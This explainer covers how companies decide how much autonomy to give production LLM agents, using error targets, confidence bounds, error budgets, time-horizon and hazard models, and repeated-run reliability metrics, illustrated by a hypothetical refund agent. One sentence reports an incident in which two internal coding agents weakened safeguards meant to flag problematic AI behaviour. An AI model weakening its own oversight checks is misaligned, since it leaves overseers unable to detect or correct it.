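# Giving production LLM agents more autonomy while keeping error rates very low

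## Production agents, autonomy and error rates

An AI agent is a large language model together with software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. The model alone takes in text and produces text. With tools, it can look up an order, change a record, run code or send an email, and use the result of each action to help choose the next. Companies already use agents for work such as insurance paperwork, customer service and software maintenance. Engineers say an agent is "in production" when it does real work for real users.

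Most production agents have little freedom because of their error rates. They follow a short sequence of steps that an engineer laid out in advance, and a person approves or checks the result. An agent that handles 95 cases in 100 correctly saves a lot of time if someone catches the other five, but without that check it will regularly make mistakes such as wrong payments. For many tasks, errors would have to be as rare as one in 1,000, or one in 100,000, before a company could sensibly stop checking each case. Better models help, but much of the work is engineering and measurement, such as limiting what an agent can access or change and finding out whether its error rate is as low as it looks.

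### One run of an agent

The harness is the software around the model. It builds the context (the text the model receives), runs the tool calls, and applies limits and checks. An agent's mistake may come from the model or the harness, so it makes sense to judge the two together. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise defines an agent as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models and acts within some environment.

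An imaginary online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and gives them to an agent. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The harness starts a run by assembling the context from the shop's instructions, the customer's message, and a list of available tools with a description of each. The model uses this context to produce a short structured text that names the order lookup tool and supplies an order number. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet. The harness parses the text, checks that the tool exists and that the agent has permission to use it, runs the lookup, and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context.

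This run takes five steps. The order lookup shows a $40 kettle delivered 19 days ago. The next call finds no earlier refunds on the order, and a third fetches the shop's policy, which allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days. The model then outputs a call to refund $40. Before running the call, the harness can compare the sum with the price paid, block a repeat refund, or wait for an employee's approval. Finally, the agent sends the customer a reply, and the harness stores a log of the run.

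The agent can make many kinds of error in those five steps. It might look up the wrong order, misread the delivery date, refuse a refund that the policy allows, or pay the right amount but misinform the customer about when it will arrive. A few lines of ordinary code in the harness can block a refund larger than the price paid, but they can't determine whether a photograph shows damage in transit or rough handling by the customer.

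### Reliability, nines and confidence bounds

Reliability means consistently correct behaviour under stated conditions over time. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses an older engineering definition from a 1990 IEEE standard, the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. An average success rate on a test specifies neither the period nor the environment. An agent that passed 99% of its tests on requests from a quiet March may do much worse in the week after Christmas, when people return gifts without receipts. This is one reason to measure reliability as well as accuracy.

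Engineers often state very high success rates in "nines". Three nines is 99.9%, or one error in 1,000, and five nines is 99.999%, or one in 100,000. For the shop, three nines would mean about ten wrong decisions a month, and five nines would mean about one every ten months.

A company can't observe such a rate directly and has to infer it from a limited number of cases. A confidence bound is the highest error rate that is still plausible given the test results, at a stated confidence, usually 95%. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 randomly chosen past requests and finds no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of handling all 100 correctly (0.97^100), so the bound is about 3%. Despite its perfect score, the agent could therefore make about 300 wrong decisions a month on 10,000 requests, which is too many to let it run unsupervised.

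### Levels of autonomy

An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person steps in. The forerunners of today's scales for agents include Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation for undersea teleoperation and the SAE J3016 standard, which grades driving automation, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Five levels cover the usual arrangements for an agent that processes cases on a company's behalf. The right-hand column of the table matches each level to the closest of the five roles that Feng and colleagues assign to an agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

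| Autonomy level | In the refund example | Closest user role |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | An employee confirms each lookup, refund and message | Operator, loosely |
| Approval of selected actions | An employee confirms only refunds above $100 | Approver |
| Review of finished work | An employee reads every case after the agent has closed it | No close match |
| Audit of a sample | An employee reads one closed case in 50 | Observer, loosely |
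| No routine review | Staff look only after a complaint or an alarm | Observer |

The match is rough because the two scales measure different things. Feng and colleagues define their levels by what the user does during the work. An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and a consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver deals only with blockers and consequential actions, and an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. These levels suit an assistant that works with someone on a research project. But Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. In the refund case that is the customer, while the person who approves or audits works for the shop. A company deciding how much checking to drop also needs finer distinctions near the top of the scale, where reading every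 closed case and reading one in 50 differ greatly in cost and in what they catch.

Feng and colleagues' main argument still applies well to production agents, though. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, and a less capable one can run alone on simple, well-scoped tasks. So a company can narrow the task until its current model is good enough, rather than wait for one that is good at everything. Giving an agent less autonomy than it could handle only takes more staff time, but giving it more causes errors.

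Approval also leaves some risks in place. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates who authorises an action from whether anyone can undo it. Money sent to the wrong account is equally hard to recover whether an employee or the agent released it. A person who approves hundreds of actions a day may also stop reading them, a risk Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping.

### How companies run agents now

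The most detailed picture of current practice comes from Pan and colleagues at three American universities, IBM Research and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and six with a pilot, and ran an online survey that drew 306 valid responses. They based their main results on the 86 responses that described a system in production or a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

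Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Research prototypes run considerably longer. The interviewed teams set their limits deliberately, citing complex problems, unpredictable planning by the model, and delay.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows. One of them built an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent completes each step by itself but cannot change the order or add its own goals. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox isolated from live systems, with rigorous automated tests on the agent's output.

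People also do most of the evaluating. Among the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% relied on human checks, 52% used a language model to judge the agent's output, and many did both. Every interviewed team that used a model as judge also used human review. In two of these teams, the judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest.

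Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark set, meaning a curated collection of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Some had good reasons. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Elsewhere, each client wants a different set-up, so a test built for one is of little use for the next. Feedback can also be slow. A coding agent's program can be compiled and tested right away, but a mistake by an agent that handles insurance may surface only later, as a financial loss or a delay for a patient. This finding matters most for anyone who wants to relax supervision, because without a test set a team can estimate its error rate only from the mistakes that reviewers and users happen to notice.

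Pan and colleagues see a paradox in their results. Practitioners most often named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top challenge (38%, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance), and yet their agents are in use. The explanation is that teams have restricted the agents until most errors do little damage:

- Some agents are read-only. One investigates faults in a live service and writes bug reports for engineers, but cannot change the service itself.
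- Others can write, but only inside a sandbox, and rule-based checks run before their changes reach the live system.
- Wrapper interfaces stand between an agent and the systems behind it and expose a few simplified operations. A refund tool of this kind might accept an order number and a reason, but no bank account.
- Role-based access gives the agent the same permissions as the person it works for, so it cannot open a file that this person couldn't open.

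Many teams also release an agent to their own staff before customers see it, since colleagues can spot errors and the consequences are smaller. Of the surveyed agents, 52% serve internal employees. Most respondents (66%) could accept a response time of minutes or longer, which often leaves time for a person to check the agent's work. For example, a refund can usually wait an hour for approval. Spoken conversation doesn't allow such waits, and the teams that build voice agents named delay as their biggest deployment problem.

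Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may endure as a deliberate design principle rather than a stopgap. Their data show convincingly that teams choose it on purpose. Whether it will last is harder to say, because some of the reported reasons may outlast others. People check agents partly because there are no good tests, which a company can fix with time and money. People also contribute knowledge of the field that the agent lacks, and that gap may close more slowly, or never in some professions.

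The study has several stated limits. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, the respondents are probably skewed towards the researchers' own networks, and the percentages are not meant as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The researchers questioned the builders but did not audit the systems, so the figures show how tightly companies control their agents, not how often those agents err.

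### What has changed since 2025

Models have improved since those interviews, and agents now finish much longer tasks alone. In November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

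Success rates also varied widely by type of task. At one company, from August to mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. A single autonomy level for all of an agent's work would be too strict for some tasks or far too loose for others. Success rates also don't measure harm done along the way. EconoTimes also mentions an OpenAI incident report from October about two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

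In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google similarly found that parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but people remain involved. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of that work. However, both companies studied their own AI research, where a task can take hours, and a five-step refund is much easier to get right. It is still unclear whether ordinary companies have moved past the ten-step limit since 2025.

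There is no established procedure for deciding when such limits may be relaxed. The closest proposal in this literature, by Feng and colleagues, is to run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add human involvement round by round until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. They leave the threshold open, and the usual test sets are too small for a strict one. OSWorld, one of the benchmarks they cite, has 369 tasks. Even if an agent completed all of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would be about 0.8%, eight times the rate that three nines allows. A company that wants to stop having people review every refund therefore has to work out for itself what error rate it can accept, what its agent and its reviewers achieve today, and how much evidence would justify the change.

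## Setting the error target for a task and for each step

A usable error target specifies a kind of error, a rate, and the unit the rate refers to, such as an action, a request or a week. If any of these is missing, two people can agree on "99.9%" and mean very different things.

From here on, the example is a larger shop whose agent receives 10,000 refund requests a week. Each request takes ten actions: the agent finds the order, checks the delivery date, looks for earlier refunds, fetches the policy, examines the customer's photograph, calculates the amount, checks the payment method, issues the refund, updates the order record and writes to the customer.

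### Failures and their severity

The work starts with a list of what can go wrong. An engineer can go through the ten actions and ask what would happen if the agent did each one wrongly, twice or not at all. For the refund itself, this gives a wrong sum, a double payment, a payment to the wrong account and a missing payment. Wrong refusals are easy to leave off the list because they cost the shop nothing immediately and some customers never complain.

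The next job is to sort the failures by their consequences. The same mistake can end in several ways. If the agent looks up the wrong order, it may notice that the item isn't a kettle and try again. It may also refund the wrong purchase, or put another customer's name and address in its reply. The size of the harm matters, and so does whether the shop can undo it. The shop settles on three classes:

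| Class | Example | Target | Allowed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor error | The reply gives the wrong date for the money's arrival | 1 in 100 requests | 100 |
| Wrong but recoverable refund | The agent pays $40 instead of $30, and the shop can correct it | 1 in 1,000 requests | 10 |
| Severe error | An unrecoverable payment, or a leak of another customer's data | 1 in 100,000 requests | 0.1 |

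Rough cost estimates help in choosing these rates. Suppose a minor error costs the shop $2 in staff time, a wrong refund $40 and a severe error $20,000. At the target rates, the three classes cost $200, $400 and $2,000 a week. Having an employee check every request at $1 each would cost $10,000 a week, so dropping the check saves money. If severe errors were ten times as frequent, they alone would cost $20,000 a week, and the check would be worth keeping as long as the employee caught most of them. The break-even point is about one severe error in 21,000 requests. The target is roughly five times stricter, which leaves some room for error in the $20,000 estimate.

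The customer bears much of the harm from a leaked address, which is a reason to set the target for severe errors lower than the shop's own losses would justify. The current staff's error rate is also a useful reference point. If employees get one refund in 200 wrong, an agent that gets one in 1,000 wrong would be a clear improvement, and a target of one in a million would be hard to defend.

### Why one percentage misleads

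Together the three targets allow about 110 errors a week, which is a success rate of 98.9%. A second agent that makes 50 errors a week would have a higher success rate, 99.5%, but if all 50 were unrecoverable payments to the wrong account, it would make 500 times as many severe errors as the target allows.

An average can also hide a group of cases that the agent handles badly. Suppose 2% of requests are gift returns, and the agent gets one in 20 of them wrong and everything else right. It then makes ten wrong refunds a week, which exactly meets the target. If gift returns rise to 20% of requests after Christmas, the same agent makes 100 wrong refunds a week. A target for each important type of request would expose the weakness before then.

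The unit of an error rate can cause as much confusion as the percentage. The agent takes 100,000 actions a week. One error per 1,000 actions means about 100 errors a week, affecting nearly 1% of requests, while one error per 1,000 requests means ten errors a week. Rates per action help engineers find the weak step, and rates per request are easier to test and to explain to customers. A count per week or year shows how much harm the company has to deal with. At the target rate, the shop would have about five severe errors a year. If its business doubled, it would have about ten, even with the same error rate.

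### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for running large online services, uses such targets to decide when developers can release changes. The 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes how a team sets an objective for a service, such as answering 99.999% of queries correctly in a quarter. The remaining 0.001% is the error budget. A fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses a fifth of it. Developers can release new versions while some budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop until the service is back within its objective. This settles a standing argument between developers, who want to release changes, and the engineers who have to keep the service running.

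The shop can use the error budget to decide how much autonomy the agent gets, as well as when to release changes. If the refund agent exceeds its budget, the shop stops changing it or has employees approve refunds again. Weekly counts vary by chance, so an agent that is exactly on target, averaging ten wrong refunds a week, will still make 14 or more in about one week in seven. Reacting to each of those weeks would waste effort. Over four weeks the budget is 40, and an on-target agent would reach 56 only about once in 100 such periods, so exceeding the budget by 40% over four weeks is much stronger evidence of a real problem than doing so in one week.

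The budget of 0.1 severe errors a week doesn't work as an allowance, because a single severe error uses up ten weeks of it. A week without a severe error is also weak evidence that the agent is within budget, since an agent with ten times the permitted rate would still have no severe errors in 37% of weeks. The sensible rule is to investigate every severe error immediately and to rely on separate evidence, gathered before launch, that the rate is low enough.

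Two habits from online services don't carry over to agents. A failed query usually shows up in the server's logs, but a wrong refund looks just like a right one, so the shop can count only the errors that someone finds against its budget. The Google engineers also argue that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost any service, because someone using a phone that works 99% of the time can't tell a service that is 99.99% reliable from one that is 99.999% reliable. That is a good reason to tolerate minor errors, but a weak one for tolerating a leaked address, which no one can undo.

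### Targets in aviation and industrial safety

Older industries work with much stricter numbers. The best known comes from American and European guidance on certifying large aircraft, which sets a limit of about one occurrence in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls. Regulators started from the accident record, in which serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours and aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. Less severe conditions have looser limits, with one in ten million hours for "hazardous" conditions and one in 100,000 for "major" ones. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure can be catastrophic,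 however improbable that failure is.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions on four safety integrity levels. It sets each level's failure target in one unit for functions that rarely have to act, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and in another for functions that act more than once a year or continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Rarely used: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Often or always in use: dangerous failures per hour |
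|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The two columns show how easily the wrong unit can make an agent look safer than it is. The refund agent's target of one severe error in 100,000 requests matches the strict end of level 4 in the first column. But the agent handles about 60 requests an hour around the clock, so the second column applies. Its target there is 0.0006 severe errors an hour, which is 60 times the limit for even level 1. The shop doesn't need a safety integrity level, because a lost payment is far less serious than a chemical fire, but it shouldn't use those levels to describe its agent.

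The shop also can't copy how aircraft and plant engineers reach these rates, which is by combining known failure rates of physical parts and building in spares. For software faults, their standards require a rigorous development process instead of a calculated failure probability. An agent that misreads a policy is more like faulty software than a worn-out valve. Still, the shop can learn from how regulators divided one overall target among many failures, because it has to divide its own target among its ten actions.

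### From a task target to a step target

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability e, the errors are independent, and any error makes the task fail. The task then succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. For a ten-step task to succeed 99.9% of the time, e has to be about one in 10,000. For the same ten steps, the target for minor errors of one in 100 requests becomes one in 1,000 per step, and the target for severe errors becomes one in a million per step.

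Even a low error rate per step can add up to a high error rate over a long task. An agent that errs once in 1,000 actions completes 99.0% of ten-action tasks correctly, but only 90.5% of 100-action tasks. This helps explain why most of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed limit their agents to ten steps or fewer.

At low error rates, the formula amounts to dividing the task target by the number of steps. That rule is safe even when errors are not independent, because the chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. Dependence can make the task's true error rate much lower than that sum. If the agent misidentifies the order in one request out of 1,000 and then gets all ten actions wrong, its error rate per action is one in 1,000. The formula gives a failure rate of about 1% of requests, but the true rate is 0.1%.

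Dividing the error target equally among the steps is seldom best. A severe error can leave the shop through only two of the ten actions, the refund and the message to the customer. If the target for severe errors is split equally between those two, each is allowed one severe error per 200,000 requests, and the shop can concentrate its checks on them. An earlier action can still cause the error, for instance by fetching the wrong customer's record, but the harm happens only when the agent issues the refund or sends the message.

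### Time horizons and the constant-hazard model

Few companies have measured their agents' reliability step by step, so a team may try to estimate it from published measurements of capability. The best known of these is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs each agent on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% therefore has an even chance of completing a typical task that takes an expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

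A company needs the horizon at 99% or 99.9%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get there. Assume the agent has the same small chance λ of failing in every minute of human work, no matter how much it has already done. This chance is called the hazard. The agent completes a task of t minutes with probability e^(−λt), where e is now the mathematical constant. This is the same product as before, with very short steps. Success falls to one half at T50 = ln 2/λ, which acts as a half-life, and to any other rate p at T = −ln p/λ. Dividing one by the other removes λ:

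T(p) / T50 = ln p / ln 0.5

Under the formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/690. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

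The constant-hazard model fitted the early data tolerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 where the formula gives 0.32. Ord attributed the gap to noise. That explanation is harder to accept for a later model. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.1. A constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon near four hours.

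Both of those measurements are uncertain, however. METR fits its curve on the assumption that an agent almost never fails very short tasks, but real agents sometimes do, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon to about seven hours. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these estimates as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly change how fast horizons double.

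The newest models have made measurement even harder. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Even so, the update's full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

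METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at 50% and 80%. A company could use that pace to estimate how fast its agent might improve, but not how good the agent is today.

### The shape of the curve

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant-hazard model and accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution, the next simplest survival model. It gives a success rate of exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Every AI model in the reanalysis had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and the humans had a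 k of about 0.37.

When k is below 1, more of the risk comes early, so an agent with the same 50% horizon fails more often on short tasks and less often on very long ones than it would if k were 1. The table applies both curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
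| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.8 seconds |

The curves differ by a factor of about two at 80%, where there are data, and by a factor of nearly 80 at 99.9%, where there are hardly any. The Weibull isn't clearly right either, since METR's own curve fits slightly better. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the one METR's curve implies. He mildly prefers the Weibull because its mechanism is more plausible, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

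The forecast is too uncertain to be useful for the refund agent. If a refund takes a person five minutes and the agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant hazard predicts about 14 failed requests a week, a little over the ten wrong refunds the shop allows, while the Weibull curve predicts about 170.

Both curves also assume that errors vanish as tasks get shorter, but they may not. One alternative that METR tried caps success at 99.5% even for the easiest task, a figure loosely based on how often people make mistakes on trivial work. With that cap, shortening a task could never raise its success rate to 99.9%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30. Most refunds probably fall in or near that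 range, so cutting a five-minute task to two minutes might do little to reduce the error rate.

Software benchmarks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios depend on the extrapolation, but a gap this large is reason enough not to set a refund agent's autonomy from a published horizon.

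### Whether hazards rise or fall during a run

A company also needs to know where in a run the risk is highest. If the hazard falls as the run goes on, the first few actions need the closest checks. If it rises, splitting up long runs should help. Three recent analyses seem to disagree about where the risk lies, largely because they measured different things.

Ord's conclusion that hazards fall comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, instead compared earlier and later steps within runs. Nine models did artificial tasks of two to 32 steps, such as keeping track of account balances or following a chain of links with a tool. On the tool task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight, and 13% of the time at 16. Across the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last,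 which Mittal reads as a rising hazard.

That reading is doubtful because a hazard is the chance of a first failure among runs that have gone well so far, while Mittal's figure appears to include steps taken after an error. If an early mistake in a balance makes every later balance wrong, accuracy falls through the run even when the chance of a new mistake stays the same. A constant chance of error per step best fitted the success rates in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also old or small by late 2026 standards. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are best ignored, since an average reliability of 0.61 per step would give about 2% success over eight steps rather than the stated 42%.

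*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that Ord's evidence can't settle the question either. METR's curve compares different tasks of different lengths rather than following one task from start to finish, and some tasks are harder than others. If half of all tasks carried a 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half 0.1%, overall success would be 68% for ten-minute tasks, 47% for one-hour tasks and 44% for two-hour tasks. The risk would seem to fall after the first few minutes, even though it is constant within each task. The real data contain such a mix. On tasks of roughly one and a half to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

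Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to test whether the hazard changes over time. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as completing a two-hour task once, since both carry two hours of the same risk. The two short runs are easier if the hazard rises, because the second hour of the long task is then more dangerous than the first, and harder if it falls. Comparing the two success rates therefore shows whether the hazard is rising or falling, provided that the runs are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute as short ones.

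Zhao applied the test to two releases of METR's results for individual runs, covering 170 and 228 tasks. No AI model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the results for all five of the most capable models pointed to a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs from separate batches. In the newer release, the results for three of five models pointed the same way, but the effect disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. Even solid evidence of a rising hazard could mean either that agents get worse as a run goes on or that longer tasks are harder for them in a way that human time doesn't capture. Only an experiment that varies the length of the same task could distinguish between these explanations.

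There is little evidence so far that agents become safer as a run goes on, and only slightly more that they become more dangerous. A team can check its own logs for either pattern by recording when the first error occurs in each run. When Mittal shortened the context that models carried from step to step, success fell faster as runs got longer, so the popular remedy of starting with a fresh context helps only if the agent keeps the facts it needs.

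### Recovery from mistakes

An agent can sometimes recover from a wrong step, although the simple product assumes that any wrong step ruins the task. For example, an agent that opens the wrong order may see a toaster where it expected a kettle, and search again. Suppose that after any mistake, the agent has an even chance of noticing and repairing it at each later action. A mistake in the last action always survives, one in the action before survives half the time, one before that a quarter of the time, and so on. The chance that the whole request fails is then about 2e instead of 10e. To reach 99.9% success, the agent may make one mistake in 2,000 actions, rather than the one in 10,000 given by the simple product.

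Task length also stops mattering much. With the same 50% chance of repair, a 100-action task would fail about as often as a ten-action one because almost all the early mistakes get fixed, so a half-life could not describe such an agent.

It is uncertain how well agents recover from mistakes. Ord took the good fit of the constant hazard as a hint that they recover poorly, and in Mittal's runs an agent that had gone wrong rarely recovered. People may do better. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the average may simply mix people of different ability. The shop can measure recovery directly by planting a mistake, such as a wrong order number, in test runs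 and counting how often the agent repairs it.

The agent has to correct a mistake before it causes harm. Noticing it after the money or the message has been sent may help the shop apologise, but it doesn't bring back a payment or a leaked address. So if the agent reliably corrects its own mistakes, the eight other actions can have looser targets, but the refund and the message must each still meet the target of one severe error in 200,000.

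## Measuring reliability as well as accuracy

Suppose the shop tests two refund agents and each handles 90% of requests correctly. The predictable agent gets every order paid partly with a gift card wrong, which is a tenth of all orders, and everything else right. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing on any request. The shop can use the predictable agent if it adds one rule to the harness that sends gift-card orders to an employee. The agent then handles the other 9,000 requests a week without a mistake. No such rule helps with the erratic agent, because whichever tenth of the requests the shop takes away, the agent still gets about 900 of the remaining 9,000 wrong.

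Repeated runs of the same requests reveal a difference between these two agents that doesn't show up in their average success rates. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

| Measure | Predictable agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
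| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| pass^20 | 90% | 12% |

The erratic agent appears 99.999% reliable by pass@5, which counts a task as solved if at least one of five runs succeeds. That figure is useful when failed runs do no harm and a program can identify a successful one, as when automated tests check a coding agent's attempts. But a refund request gets one run, and if that run pays the wrong account, a later success doesn't undo the payment.

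For the same reason, pass^5 doesn't predict how many mistakes the shop will see. Without a rule, both agents make about 1,000 a week. It does show whether the mistakes recur on the same requests, and therefore whether a rule could avoid them.

When there are few runs, raising the observed success rate to the power k gives a biased estimate of pass^k. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the unbiased estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, four successes in five runs give a pass^2 estimate of 0.6 (6 of 10 pairs), while squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 0.64.

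### Repeated runs of recent models

Real agents fall between these two extremes. pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) note in *Beyond pass@1* that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of its retail runs but passed all eight runs on only 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the model was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

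Newer models also succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, including refunds, and ran each task 20 times. Code then checked whether the right records had changed and nothing else had. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and passed all 20 on 47.5% of tasks. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks but every time on only 11%, so its results were mixed on 78%. A newer model is not always the better choice. On the retail tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 76% of runs and the later GPT-6 Astra in 72%, though the margins of error overlap.

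The best model can depend on which measure a company uses. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. A stable overall score is also weak evidence of reliability. In the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most between runs, but the ups and downs cancelled out, so its total score was the steadiest.

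Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied three reasons why an agent might fail a task it has already solved: randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions, and variation in the agent's approach. Ambiguous instructions are the easiest for a company to fix. If the refund agent approves a request in three runs and refuses it in two, the shop's policy may not cover the case.

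### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated runs capture only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure the rest. The Princeton researchers derived twelve metrics, in four groups, from how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
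|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data formats and tool names change, and when users word a request differently |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is right on average (calibration), whether it separates successes from failures (discrimination), and the Brier score, which combines the two |
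| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a given task:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one split evenly between success and failure scores 0. The predictable agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. With few runs, chance raises the score on average. Over five runs, the erratic agent would average about 0.71, and an agent that succeeded half the time at random would average 0.2 instead of 0.

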